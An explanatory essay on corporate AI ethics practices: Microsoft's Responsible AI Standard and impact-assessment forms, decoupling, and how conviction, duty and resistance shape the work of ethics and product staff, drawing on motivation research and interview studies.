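# Corporate AI ethics practices: conviction, duty and resistance among staff

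## What do companies ask of their staff in the name of AI ethics?

AI ethics work is any task done during the development of an AI system to find, prevent or reduce harm the system could cause. Companies usually call it responsible AI. The harm may be mundane, such as a speech recogniser failing on some accents, or extreme, such as a model helping someone build a weapon. In either case, staff mostly fill in forms, run statistical tests, write documentation and sit in review meetings.

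Some companies employ people full time in official AI ethics or safety jobs. In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2023) read 79 job postings from 2020 to 2022, interviewed 14 people in such jobs, and sorted the jobs into seven occupations: technical researcher, policy or social researcher, data scientist, engineer, manager, director and policy analyst. An engineer might build tools that monitor a system for bias, while a director tries to get the whole company to adopt its own principles.

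Many more people deal with AI ethics as product staff than as ethics staff. Product staff are the engineers, data scientists, designers and managers whose main job is to build and ship AI systems. For them, ethics work is usually an assigned duty, required by a rule or a manager on top of their regular work. Champions are employees, among both ethics staff and product staff, who promote AI ethics work out of personal motivation.

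### The practices, in the order a project meets them

Microsoft has published its rules and forms in enough detail that an outsider can follow a project through them. The same sequence of steps is common at other companies, though the specifics differ.

It starts with principles, which senior managers, lawyers and ethics staff write for everyone else. Microsoft has six: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Most of them fit in a sentence, such as "AI systems should be understandable." Nobody can build software from a sentence like that. The *Responsible AI Standard* that Microsoft (2022) released is an attempt to fill the gap. It divides the six principles into 17 goals, most of them with numbered requirements that a product team must meet. (Three of the 17 simply point to the company's existing rules on privacy, security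 and accessibility.)

Companies also ask staff, mostly those who work on products, to take training. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the company has trained thousands of engineers and product managers on the risks of agents, AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf. One topic was prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the system reads. Such training may not be enough. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI. In more than 120 of them, even staff with ethics tasks often lacked the expertise or training to do them well.

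Early in a project, the product team completes an impact assessment, a form that lists who the system could harm, how, and what the team will do about it. Under the Standard, reviewers must approve the form before development starts. The team then has to revisit it at least once a year, whenever it adds a new intended use, and before each new release stage.

Once there is data and a model, data scientists test for fairness by checking whether the system works about equally well for different groups, or gives them opportunities at similar rates. Free toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 calculate the metrics. Deng and colleagues found that user researchers increasingly take part too, because they hear from users about failures that the metrics don't capture.

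Documentation records how the team built and tested the system, and what the system is unsuited for. Engineers and data scientists write most of it, often in a standard format such as a model card (a short factual summary of a model) or a datasheet (the same for a data set). Microsoft requires a public Transparency Note for any platform service it offers to outside customers. In some companies, the quality of this paperwork now counts towards an employee's performance targets.

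A review gate is a point in development that a project needs approval to pass. Reviewers within the product organisation handle ordinary cases and ethics staff take the serious ones. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) records more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026, and pre-release reviews of nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. These figures measure workload, not how many launches the reviews changed.

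After release, the product team is supposed to monitor the system. The Standard calls for channels through which customers and the public can report failures, and a plan to roll the system back, including how long that would take. If evidence emerges that the system is unfit for some use, the team must either stop advertising that use and warn customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system. The team refers problems it cannot resolve to the Office of Responsible AI, the company's central group of ethics staff.

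### A CV-screening tool meets the form

A Microsoft team planning a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants for a recruiter would have to complete the impact assessment template that Microsoft (2022) published alongside the Standard. Other organisations have also used the template. A New Zealand government team completed it for a chatbot pilot, and the resulting *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT* is public under that country's Official Information Act.

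The opening pages are administrative. Someone, probably the product manager, enters the authors, the reviewers, the planned release dates, a plain-language description, and the countries and languages in which the tool will operate. Then the team defines the tool's intended uses. In the accompanying guide, Microsoft (2022) marks this as group work and recommends that the team first list every use it can think of, however outlandish, and sort them afterwards. Ranking applicants for office jobs is an intended use. Deciding which current staff to lay off would be an unsupported use, because nobody designed or tested the tool for it. An applicant who hides keywords in white text to raise a score is misusing the tool.

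For each intended use, the team has to explain why the tool solves the problem, which is harder than it looks. For example, a model that learns from past hiring decisions predicts whom recruiters would have picked, which may have little to do with who does the job well. The guide gives a similar warning about systems that read emotion from faces, because a visible smile is a poor measure of an internal emotion.

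The team then fills in a table of stakeholders, with the benefits and harms for each. The guide lists ten categories of stakeholder as prompts, including end users (recruiters), decision subjects (applicants), malicious actors, bystanders, and regulators. One harm the team might list is that no person reads the application of a qualified applicant with an unusual career path. The team must also name who will oversee the tool in operation and rate how much people control it on a five-step scale. The scale runs from staff only responding to system alerts to the tool doing nothing until a person approves.

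The team can hardly argue that the fairness questions do not concern it. One of the 17 goals, labelled F2, covers any system whose output directly affects who gets resources or opportunities in certain fields, including employment. The guide's example is a hiring system that scans résumés and tends to favour men because of the historical data behind it. The team must identify the groups at risk and explain how the tool might affect each.

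The team then describes predictable errors, in which the tool rates a good applicant too low or a poor one too high. It also checks the tool against three triggers for what Microsoft calls a Sensitive Use. One trigger is an effect on a person's legal position or life opportunities, which again include employment, so the team has to report the tool to the Office of Responsible AI and follow any extra requirements that result. After a section on data, the team lists all the harms in one table, with a first idea for reducing each. At minimum, the product manager checks that the form is complete. Reviewers sign it and confirm that people with different expertise worked on it.

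The form commits the team to later work. Under F2, the team must set a maximum acceptable difference between groups and test the finished tool against it. If the tool screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women and shortlists 300 of the men and 210 of the women, the selection rates are 30% and 21%. That is a difference of 9 percentage points and a ratio of 0.21/0.30 = 0.7. The tool would pass if the team had set its limit at 10 points, but fail if the team had required a ratio of at least 0.8, a rule of thumb from American employment law. The Standard lets the team choose both the measure and the number.

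A failed test does not block the release by itself. The team must rework the design to shrink the gap, consult a lawyer about trade-offs, document any "justifiable factors" behind the remaining gap, and tell customers about it. A decision to block the release would have to come from the Office of Responsible AI.

Almost everyone who answers a question on this form works on the product. Applicants appear in the tables, but no question requires the team to speak to one. The Standard only recommends talking to affected groups, so a busy team can skip these conversations. Practice elsewhere suggests that many teams do. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten, and found that companies consult outsiders mainly for commercial reasons such as customer value and compliance. The customer for a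 CV-screening tool is the employer, so commercial motives give the team little reason to talk to applicants.

The template dates from 2022, and its questions may have changed since then. Microsoft has revised the Standard behind it. The Standard now has core requirements for every system and others that apply only in particular scenarios, and it treats models, platform services and applications separately.

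### From advocates to procedures

Little of this existed when researchers began to study the subject. Deng and colleagues' search starts from 2018, the year they say most technology companies began to engage with responsible AI. In the early studies, the work depended on individual staff who championed it. Developers found biases by accident or started informal checks after a casual chat at work. Many had never tested for fairness, and some had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than to look for problems.

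Studies from 2023 onwards describe AI ethics work as more like a profession, with job titles, dedicated pipelines for fairness testing, mandatory checklists, internal audits and steering committees. But practitioners still describe ethics teams as badly understaffed, and they worry that documentation is turning into box-ticking, done with the least effort that will pass.

From 2023 the largest AI developers also adopted frontier safety frameworks, which are published rules for testing their most capable models and for what the developers will do if those models prove dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Unlike an impact assessment, which starts from a product and the people it affects, a frontier framework focuses on what a model can do regardless of the product it is used in, such as whether it could help someone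 carry out a serious cyberattack. Specialist researchers do most of this testing, so an ordinary product engineer may never take part. Microsoft uses both systems, and in the past year it updated its Frontier Governance Framework to cover loss of control, the risk that people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system.

### Decoupling

A company can have all of these practices on paper and still build the same products. Sociologists call this decoupling, an idea that goes back to a 1977 paper by John Meyer and Brian Rowan. They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because the outside world expects them, but keep those structures separate from daily work so that it can carry on undisturbed. In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling.

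Policy–practice decoupling is a gap between the rule and what people do. For example, the CV team is supposed to complete its impact assessment before development starts, but someone fills it in the week before launch, copying from an older form. Means–ends decoupling is a gap between what people do and the result it should bring. In this case, the CV team does everything on time and in good faith, and brings the selection rates close together, but hiring gets no fairer, perhaps because recruiters override the ranking or because the score never measured ability.

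Stricter enforcement helps when people ignore a rule, but not when they follow it to no effect. In the second case, it may even make things worse by adding work and a paper trail that looks like success. Deng and colleagues suspect that responsible AI is following a pattern Lauren Edelman described in her research on American anti-discrimination law. Companies responded to that law with personnel procedures, and courts accepted the procedures as evidence of good conduct, even though the treatment of workers could stay the same.

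### What the research rests on

Most of what outsiders know about corporate AI ethics practices comes from asking the people involved. The broadest collection of this research is a review by Deng and colleagues from August 2026, which covers peer-reviewed studies up to August 2025 that drew on industry practitioners directly. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases, and followed citations until they found no new papers. The field is young, with two of the 161 papers dating from 2019 and 49 from 2024.

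Of these papers, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops (some combined methods). Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches and questions people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments.

Interviews reveal obstacles that no policy document would mention, and when people at unconnected companies describe the same one, it is probably real. More than 120 of the papers report that companies give ethics work a lower priority than other AI development. That is hard to dismiss, but because the figure counts papers rather than companies, it cannot be used to estimate how many firms neglect the work. People who agree to an interview about ethics are also likely to care about it more than their colleagues do. Surveys reach more people but have sampling problems too. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of their 130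 respondents through Prolific, a website for paid research participants that offered no way to filter directly for AI practitioners.

The evidence of progress since 2018 also needs careful reading, because the early and late studies mostly involve different people at different companies. Once formal ethics jobs exist, researchers can recruit the people who hold them, which by itself would make the field look more professional. The better evidence comes from one study in the review, in which researchers interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

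Only two of the 161 papers are experiments, so there is very little evidence that any given practice causes a team to build differently. The review also excludes studies without human participants, such as technical evaluations of tools, which narrows the evidence further. Staff can often say whether their team follows a rule, so this literature is fairly useful for detecting policy–practice decoupling. Means–ends decoupling is hard to detect this way, because an engineer who ran every required test may not know whether the product harmed fewer people.

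Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, and all nine have published studies of the kind they review, which is a reason for caution about what they chose to emphasise. However, their most prominent complaint is that companies under-resource this work, so the paper does not seem promotional.

Participants were also mostly Western, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia. It is unclear how much of the sample was American, because the review says in one place that about 80% of papers included participants from the United States and in another that 38% recruited there. Most of the studies concern older predictive systems, such as CV-screening tools, rather than generative AI. The review lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that researchers still need to study.

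## How do conviction, duty and resistance differ, and how common is each?

Conviction, duty and resistance differ mainly in motive. Two engineers may complete the same impact assessment, one out of worry about the people the system could harm and the other just to be done with the form. Telling the three apart therefore takes a theory of motives as well as evidence about behaviour. The theory that fits best comes from psychologists who mostly studied pupils, patients and athletes.

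### From outside pressure to conviction

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan set out self-determination theory in 1985, after more than a decade of experiments on how rewards affect people's interest in a task. *Self-determination theory and work motivation* (Gagné and Deci, 2005) applied it to jobs. Deci and Ryan were more interested in the kind of motivation people have than in the amount, which most earlier theories of work dealt with. They were interested above all in how far people experience what they do as their own choice.

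Amotivation is at one end of Gagné and Deci's scale and means that a person has no intention of doing the task. External regulation is next, in which the person acts to get a reward or avoid a penalty and stops when neither is at stake. Their example is "I work when the boss is watching."

In introjected regulation, a person has taken in a rule without accepting it. An engineer who thinks impact assessments are pointless may still do them carefully because skipping one would feel shameful. The engineer acts under this pressure even when no boss is watching.

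Identified regulation begins when a person accepts the purpose of a task. Few nurses find bathing patients interesting, but a nurse who values patients' comfort does it willingly. If that value also fits with the nurse's other commitments, in and out of work, Deci and Ryan call the result integrated regulation. Intrinsic motivation is at the far end of the scale, where a person does the task because it is interesting.

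Psychologists use "internalisation" for everything from introjection to integration. In the fuller sense, which starts at identification, someone has come to accept a task's purpose as their own. Most people call this conviction, but research on AI ethics often calls it intrinsic motivation. For example, *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines champions of responsible AI (RAI) as people "intrinsically motivated" to advocate ethical practices. But a champion who spends a weekend documenting a data set out of concern for the people in it has internalised the purpose of the work, and is intrinsically motivated to do it only if they enjoy writing documentation.

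Gagné and Deci report that internalised motivation predicts persistence at dull, effortful tasks better than intrinsic motivation does, which matters because much AI ethics work is dull. Someone who enjoys hunting for strange failures might also spend too long on interesting ones and neglect serious ones.

A person can therefore fully support a task they are required to do, as the nurse does. Requirements may even help, because people need some structure or limit to internalise, whereas intrinsic motivation needs none. The theory doesn't treat the types as stages, so an employee could accept a new rule's purpose on the day it arrives, or comply for ten years without ever accepting it.

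According to Gagné and Deci, people tend to take in a rule when they feel competent at the task and connected to the others who value it. How much autonomy they have mostly determines whether they come to endorse the rule or just feel guilty about breaking it.

Deci and three colleagues tested part of this in a 1994 laboratory experiment. They varied whether participants got a meaningful reason for a task, an acknowledgement that it might be boring, and language that stressed choice over control. They then gave participants free time and recorded how long they continued the task. Participants internalised the task more when they had more of these supports. With two or three supports, those who continued longer also tended to value the task more and feel freer while doing it. With one or none, they tended to value it less, which looks more like guilt than agreement.

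A 1996 study of medical students is closer to professional ethics. Students whose instructors gave them more autonomy internalised more of the values the course taught, and this predicted whether they acted on those values six months after the course. Still, most of the evidence Gagné and Deci had in 2005 came from laboratories, schools and clinics, and Deci was reviewing his own theory.

The kind of motive should matter more for some ethics tasks than for others. Gagné and Deci argue that autonomous motivation improves performance on tasks that need judgement or creativity, but makes little difference on tasks with a fixed procedure. Comparing the selection rates of men and women follows a procedure, so a reluctant data scientist can do it about as well as a keen one. A reluctant data scientist will probably do worse at working out who else a hiring tool might harm, because that task has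 no procedure.

### Three engineers and one form

Suppose three engineers, Ines, Mark and Yusuf, each build a CV-screening tool and complete the same impact assessment. They list the same harms and all pass review. Ines completes the assessment because the release system blocks any project without one. Mark doubts it helps anyone, but he has told colleagues he cares about fairness and would feel like a fraud if he skimped on it. Yusuf thinks applicants deserve a fair reading and the assessment is a sensible way to check whether they get one.

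If the company exempted small pilots from the requirement, Ines would stop, but Mark and Yusuf would probably carry on. Seeing who keeps up the effort when nobody is checking therefore distinguishes external pressure from the other motives, but it doesn't distinguish guilt from conviction. The 1994 experiment had the same problem, and the researchers could tell the two apart only because they had also asked participants how they felt about the task.

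Some people also follow rules simply because they are rules. The University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025) summarises research in which many people conformed without any added pressure. The researchers identified respect for rules and the expectations of others as the two most influential reasons. An engineer who respects rules in this way would fill in the form carefully even when nobody was watching, while having no opinion about its purpose.

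Willingness to delay a launch is a harder test because staff have something to lose by it. If each engineer found, a week before release, that the tool scored applicants with career breaks too low and that a fix would take three weeks, Yusuf would be the most likely to ask for a delay. But Ines would ask too if the rules clearly banned the release, and Yusuf might keep quiet if his visa depended on his job. A request for delay shows that a motive outweighed what the engineer stood to lose in that company at that moment, but silence doesn't show that the motive was absent.

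Work that no rule requires is probably more revealing. Yusuf might phone a few rejected applicants, or reopen the assessment when he hears that recruiters have started using the tool for promotions. To be confident about anyone's motive, though, a researcher would want to know both what the person does once the requirement is gone and what reasons they give in private. Psychologists have a standard questionnaire for studying reasons, in which people rate how true each possible reason for doing a task is for them, such as keeping the boss happy, avoiding guilt or believing that it matters.

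### Can a requirement weaken conviction?

Yusuf did the work willingly. If his company now makes it compulsory and punishes omissions, he may start to care less, an effect economists call crowding out. *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) explains how this would work and reviews the evidence for it.

In this model, people work on a task until the burden of another hour would outweigh its value to them. A mandate attaches consequences to neglect, which in effect reduces the burden of each hour of work. It can also change how much people value the work.

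Suppose, with invented numbers, that Yusuf's first hour on the form is worth 10 to him and each further hour is worth 1 less. The burden of the work starts at 2 and rises by 1 an hour, so he stops after 4 hours, when value and burden are both 6. A mandate with penalties lowers the burden by 2 throughout. If nothing else changed, he would now work 5 hours. But if he also feels distrusted and the starting value drops from 10 to 6, he works 3 hours. The change in his hours is the change in value minus the change in burden, divided by the combined steepness of the two lines: (−4 + 2) / 2 = −1.

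Ines starts from a value of 2, so she does nothing without the mandate. With it she works 1 hour, and she had no conviction to lose. The two of them work 4 hours in total both before and after the mandate, but it shifts 1 of those hours from the person who cared to Ines, who didn't. Whether a real mandate does more good than harm would depend on how many people of each kind a company employs and how it treats the ones who already care.

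Frey and Jegen say that an intervention crowds out motivation when people see it as controlling. They then feel less in charge of their actions, and feel that nobody has recognised the commitment they already had. If people see the intervention as supportive, it can strengthen their motivation instead, an effect known as crowding in.

When an Israeli daycare centre began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and the number stayed high after the centre dropped the fine. In a Swiss survey, 50.8% of residents said they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community, but only 24.6% agreed when the question included compensation of 2,500 to 7,500 francs a year for each resident. The size of the payment made no significant difference.

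There is less evidence from workplaces, but some of it bears more directly on reviews and audits. In a study of 116 managers in Dutch firms in 1985, those whom a parent company evaluated more closely worked longer hours, while those whom their own chief executive evaluated more closely worked shorter hours. Frey and Jegen argue that monitoring does more damage in a personal relationship, where it signals distrust. That would be a reason not to have an engineer's own boss police the ethics forms, although hours are a crude measure of effort and don't measure its quality.

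In case studies of how airlines dealt with late flights, the more precisely an airline traced each delay to whoever caused it, the worse its punctuality. The most successful airline recorded a "team delay" instead, which gave staff less reason to blame each other or cover things up. A company that uses fairness tests to find a culprit could have the same problem.

Psychologists have argued over crowding out for decades. Two reviews in the 1990s concluded that the effect was largely a myth. Deci, Ryan and a colleague replied in 1999 that those reviews had left out nearly 20% of the relevant studies as outliers and had included dull tasks, for which participants had no motivation to lose. Frey and Jegen agreed with the reply in their survey, but the argument continued, and *Theory and evidence in psychology and economics about motivation crowding out* still calls the effect's practical importance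 controversial.

The point about dull tasks suggests that a mandate is unlikely to demotivate product staff who never wanted to do AI ethics work, but could demotivate the champions. Smith School of Business' *The Curious Link Between Truth-Telling and Autonomy* describes an experiment on honest reporting that found roughly this split. Management controls made people with strong internal motivation report less honestly, and people with strong external motivation report more honestly.

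The type of reward matters too. The 1999 analysis found no harm from rewards that don't depend on a specific task, such as a salary, so paying people to do ethics work full time shouldn't reduce their motivation. Rewards for high-quality work raised motivation in supportive settings, compared with no reward and no feedback, though praise alone raised it more. Companies that count good documentation towards performance targets may therefore do no harm if they judge its quality fairly, but may do some if they only count forms.

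Two other findings suggest that rules can coexist with conviction or even create it. *Shifting from Soft to Hard Law* (2023) examined 12 Indonesian firms after the country made corporate social responsibility compulsory, and found that the law did not displace the firms' voluntary moral initiatives. It analysed firms' programmes, however, so it could have missed changes in individual employees' motives. In experiments that Kara-Yakoubian (2026) describes in *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral*, people judged the same act as more wrong after learning that it was illegal. An engineer who had never thought about biased rankings might likewise take them more seriously once the company bans them.

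### Programmes based on compliance and on values

Other industries had ethics programmes long before AI companies did. Researchers usually distinguish a compliance orientation, which aims to prevent, detect and punish violations, from a values orientation, which aims to affirm shared ethical values. Most programmes combine the two.

Weaver and Treviño (1999), in *Compliance and values oriented ethics programs*, surveyed employees of a large American financial services company. The company did better on seven measured outcomes where employees saw the programme as values-oriented, and on four of those seven where they saw it as compliance-oriented. Willingness to report misconduct depended on the combination of the two orientations. The study therefore doesn't support the idea that compliance is useless or harmful.

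*Can Businesses Effectively Regulate Employee Conduct?* (Tyler and Blader, 2005) compared two ways of getting employees to follow company rules. Command and control relies on outside forces such as surveillance, while self-regulation relies on employees wanting to follow the rules. The research covered both rule-breaking and adherence to policy, and found in both of its studies that self-regulation had the larger influence. In a summary for NYU Stern, Tyler and Blader trace self-regulation to whether employees judge that the organisation's moral values match their own and that its authority is legitimate.

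Staff also seem to care about why a programme exists. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen surveyed more than 2,800 employees of six large American companies, according to Workforce's *How Your Ethics Programs Are Perceived* (1999). The firm found that programmes were more likely to succeed when employees thought management had set them up to guide behaviour and support company values. They did worse when employees thought the aim was to catch lawbreakers or improve the company's image. An AI company could expect the same reaction if its staff suspect ethics washing, the use of ethics work as public relations.

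All of this evidence is limited because the surveys link employees' opinions of a programme to the same employees' reports about themselves and their workplace. People who already care about ethics may view the programme more favourably, and good managers may produce both the favourable views and the good conduct. A company might therefore gain nothing by relabelling its compliance rules as values.

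Sometimes a rule gets in the way of what an employee thinks is right. Earlier research found that acting morally at work raises intrinsic motivation, which in turn makes people more proactive. In *Moral or Lawful?*, Kundro, Croitoru and Helgason (2024) argue that legal constraints on moral behaviour reverse this benefit, so that employees feel less motivated and do less on their own initiative. They expect the constraints to do less damage when employees see them as a necessary evil. They tested this with a field study of employees at a company in a heavily regulated industry and two experiments whose hypotheses and methods they registered in advance.

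The two methods complement each other well, since the field study deals with real constraints and the experiments can isolate their effect. AI teams face similar conflicts. A data scientist may want to test a hiring tool for racial bias but find that privacy rules stop the team from collecting applicants' race. If Kundro and colleagues are right, this could demotivate someone who wanted to do more than the minimum, and it would help if the company explained why the privacy rule is worth having.

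The direction of these effects, such as the benefit of giving reasons and some autonomy, probably carries over to AI companies, but there is much less reason to expect the same sizes. Large financial firms resemble AI companies in some ways, with salaried professionals, heavy deadlines and centrally set policies. A bank's ethics programme, however, mostly concerns the employee's own conduct, and an employee who takes a bribe generally knows it. AI ethics work requires people to anticipate how a product will affect strangers. That takes skill as well as willingness, and Deng and colleagues' review found that most of the literature reported a lack of expertise. People internalise tasks more readily when they feel competent at them, so poor training could hold back conviction even in a company that gets everything else right.

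### Avoidance and dissent

People use "resistance" for two kinds of behaviour with nearly opposite aims. Avoidance is resistance to AI ethics work, as when an engineer who wants the team to meet its launch date tells a reviewer that a CV-screening tool raises no fairness issues. Dissent is resistance to the employer on ethical grounds, as when an engineer refuses to build the tool's ranking feature because it would treat applicants unfairly.

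People who avoid ethics work may well see themselves as loyal. Dahling and colleagues discuss pro-social rule breaking, the management researcher Elizabeth Morrison's term for deliberately breaking a rule to serve the organisation or its stakeholders, for example by working more efficiently. An engineer who skips the impact assessment to ship a feature on time could give that justification. The dissenting engineer, by contrast, puts an ethical concern above what the company wants.

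The same act can belong to either category. An engineer might leave the form blank because it is a nuisance, or because signing it would make a product they think should not exist look respectable. Asking what the engineer would accept instead helps distinguish the two motives. Someone who finds the form a nuisance would be happy with a shorter one or none, while someone who objects to the product wants more scrutiny or the project cancelled.

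Managers who confuse avoidance with dissent are likely to choose the wrong response. Persuading staff that AI harms are serious should reduce avoidance, but it may well increase dissent, because people who care about harm are more likely to object when the company goes ahead anyway.

### Five profiles among 29 practitioners

Nahar and colleagues sorted 29 people who work with machine learning into five profiles, as a by-product of an experiment on whether fictional stories of harm get people to think harder about their own systems.

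| Profile | People | How the researchers describe them |
|---|---|---|
| Resistors | 2 | Reject responsible AI as irrelevant or hype |
| Indifferents | 6 | Say that it matters but have done little about it |
| Followers | 7 | Do it because their company enforces it |
| Learners | 9 | Know little about it but are eager to learn |
| Champions | 5 | Already motivated, and advocate it |

Nahar and colleagues classified people using a survey and a short conversation about what each person had done about fairness and harm in past projects. They gave more weight to past behaviour than to stated values. They also gave each participant a championship score from 0 to 5, where 1 meant active opposition, 3 meant following processes reluctantly and 5 meant promoting the work among colleagues. They then based the profiles on how participants behaved and what they said.

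The six indifferents are the people who rated responsible AI as important in the survey but whose accounts of past work showed little sign of it. Researchers who relied on the survey alone could have counted them as supporters.

The sample can't show what share of practitioners are resistors or champions, although 7% of participants were resistors and 17% were champions. The researchers advertised on LinkedIn, Twitter and a Slack community for data scientists, and described the study as being about evaluating machine learning in general so that people with no interest in ethics would apply. From the 291 responses, they removed entries that looked careless or fraudulent. They also filtered people by their stated interest in responsible AI, because they wanted participants who were not champions, so the share of champions depends partly on the filter. Five champions were selected anyway, which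 suggests that a screening survey is a poor predictor of what someone is like in conversation.

The number of resisters is probably too low, because few people like to tell a university researcher that they don't care about harm. Two people resisted openly, and one of them said of responsible AI, "I don't really believe in it, to be honest." Nahar and colleagues suspect that some of the people they classed as indifferent held the same views but were being polite.

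Even a random sample of 29 people would leave a lot of room for error. If 2 of the 29 were resistors, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 2% to 22%. For 5 champions, it would run from about 8% to 35%.

The profiles also don't exactly match the types of motivation. Followers sound like Ines, but some could be closer to Mark, since the study didn't measure guilt. "Learner" describes what a person knows more than what drives them, and a learner who finds out about a harm might become a champion or lose interest. None of the five profiles describes dissent. A practitioner who thought their employer did far too little about ethics would most likely appear in the table as a champion.

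Nahar and colleagues describe non-champions as the majority of practitioners but cite no count. The claim is plausible, given how many product staff deal with AI ethics only as an assigned duty. Their study is better evidence that people with similar job titles take quite different stances than of how common each stance is.

A larger survey would reduce the random error, but people would still have reasons to misreport their motives. *The Moralization of Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) argues that people have come to see enjoying work as a virtue, so employees face social pressure to say they enjoy theirs. The pressure is presumably stronger for employees who work on ethics.

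Badly chosen answer options can also hide the people a researcher is looking for. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) analysed 98 records from a survey of how staff in a software organisation used AI tools. A question about the organisation's AI policy included the answer "Yes, and follows it" but had no separate answer for employees who knew the policy and ignored it, so the survey could not measure how many there were. A survey of AI ethics work would need an option for such employees, a list of reasons to rate, and some check on what respondents had done in their last few projects.

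## What happens to staff who do ethics work out of conviction?

Some of the first people to do AI ethics work inside companies did it on top of their official jobs. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States, in late 2019. Eleven of the 26 volunteered their time outside their official role, and 14 worked alone rather than in a team.

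In several cases, volunteers prompted a company to set up a full-time team by investigating possible bias in a model on its way to release. But many volunteers struggled to fit the work into their performance evaluations, and some risked their careers. Raising a concern also didn't mean that anyone would act on it. One data scientist who volunteered with an ethics team said that more senior people made the decisions.

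Unpaid ethics work suggests conviction, though ambition could also explain it. Of the 15 interviewees with official ethics roles in Rakova and colleagues' study, seven had moved into them from another job in the same organisation. The share of volunteers among the interviewees can't be generalised to the industry, because the researchers recruited through referrals and accepted only people who already did some ethics work.

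Companies had created more official ethics posts by 2022, when Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) did the research for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars to get to know the field, then contacted more than 150 people. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements, advice from company lawyers or privacy concerns. The 25 interviews were mainly with current and former ethics staff at large companies, but four were with people who worked in machine learning and had no ethics role.

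The 40 hours took place outside companies, so the study's account of daily life inside them comes from the interviews. The refusals could bias this account in either direction. People who signed confidentiality agreements may have had the most serious disputes to describe. But Ali and colleagues told participants they were interested in barriers and challenges, which may have attracted people with complaints.

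They didn't measure motives either, and most of their interviewees were paid to do this work. But several described pressing an issue even though it hurt them in some way, and someone who only wanted to meet a job description would have little reason to do that.

### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Ethics staff mostly described product teams as agreeable, and one staff member, Kate (all names are pseudonyms), said that everyone was happy to help. Difficulties began when a recommendation would require a team to spend time or money.

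Senior managers set launch dates, and product managers controlled the people and budgets needed to meet them. Fixing a fairness problem might take a new data set, new labels or extra testing. If nobody had budgeted for this, ethics staff had to persuade the product team to pay for it. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, remembered teams saying they had no time because they had to launch.

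Teams often made this worse by consulting ethics staff only after they had trained the model, when the only options left were a rushed fix or a delay. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the idea stage and could still change a project's direction. Gabriel, who had a background in philosophy, thought early involvement would remove most of the tension and wondered why teams came to review so late. Ali and colleagues suggest that companies run ethics and product development as separate activities with separate aims, a form of decoupling. Teams may also come late because they don't have to come early and have little to gain by risking a delay.

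Ethics results are also hard to measure. Companies manage product teams by a few main metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, and these affect promotions. James was an intern at a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence that the platform contributed to real-life harm. The evidence had to be strong enough to convince managers that the company would lose more money by ignoring the problem than by slowing users down. He never saw evidence as concrete as that while he was there.

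An invented example helps to explain why. Suppose a delay on resharing posts would cost a company £200,000 a year in advertising but remove a 2% yearly chance of a scandal costing £20 million. The expected saving is 0.02 × £20 million = £400,000 a year, twice the cost. The company could measure the lost advertising within weeks by running a trial on live users. But in 98 years out of 100 there would have been no scandal anyway, so the delay would look like a waste of money. If the true chance were 0.5%, the expected saving would be £100,000 and the delay would lose money. The company couldn't tell 2% from 0.5% with a few years of data. The calculation also leaves out any harm to users that costs the company nothing.

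Many ethics staff tried to develop their own metrics. When one recommended fairness toolkits to engineers, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often no law or standard specified one. Ali and colleagues point out that people can spend a lot of time trying to measure a goal that may not be measurable, instead of adopting practices that would probably help. Some product teams also expected fairness work to make their models less accurate. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, often encountered this fear but did not find that accuracy fell.

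Constant reorganisation was the other barrier. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried. Reorganisations are stressful for product teams too, but they probably do more damage to ethics staff, who depend on knowing whom to ask and having earned that person's trust.

Two small checks suggest that ethics staff weren't exaggerating how marginal they were. Siva, a director at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that ethics issues rarely came up. Yet academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. This is a small sample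 of acquaintances, but product managers are the people whose cooperation ethics staff need most.

### Persuasion in place of authority

Most of the ethics staff in the study had no power to require a change or stop a release. Senior managers had approved their teams but often gave them little authority or money. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said sometimes no vice-president would defend the team when it got in the way of a launch. Ali and colleagues call such staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to build support for each change themselves.

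To some extent, employers advertise for the skills that persuasion takes. Rismani and Moon list relationship building among the skills expected of directors of responsible AI, and stakeholder engagement among those expected of managers. But persuasion produces uneven results. One team takes the advice, while another with the same problem becomes defensive, or acknowledges the criticism but says it won't act. In a 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, which Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. That figure is a share of auditors, not of recommendations.

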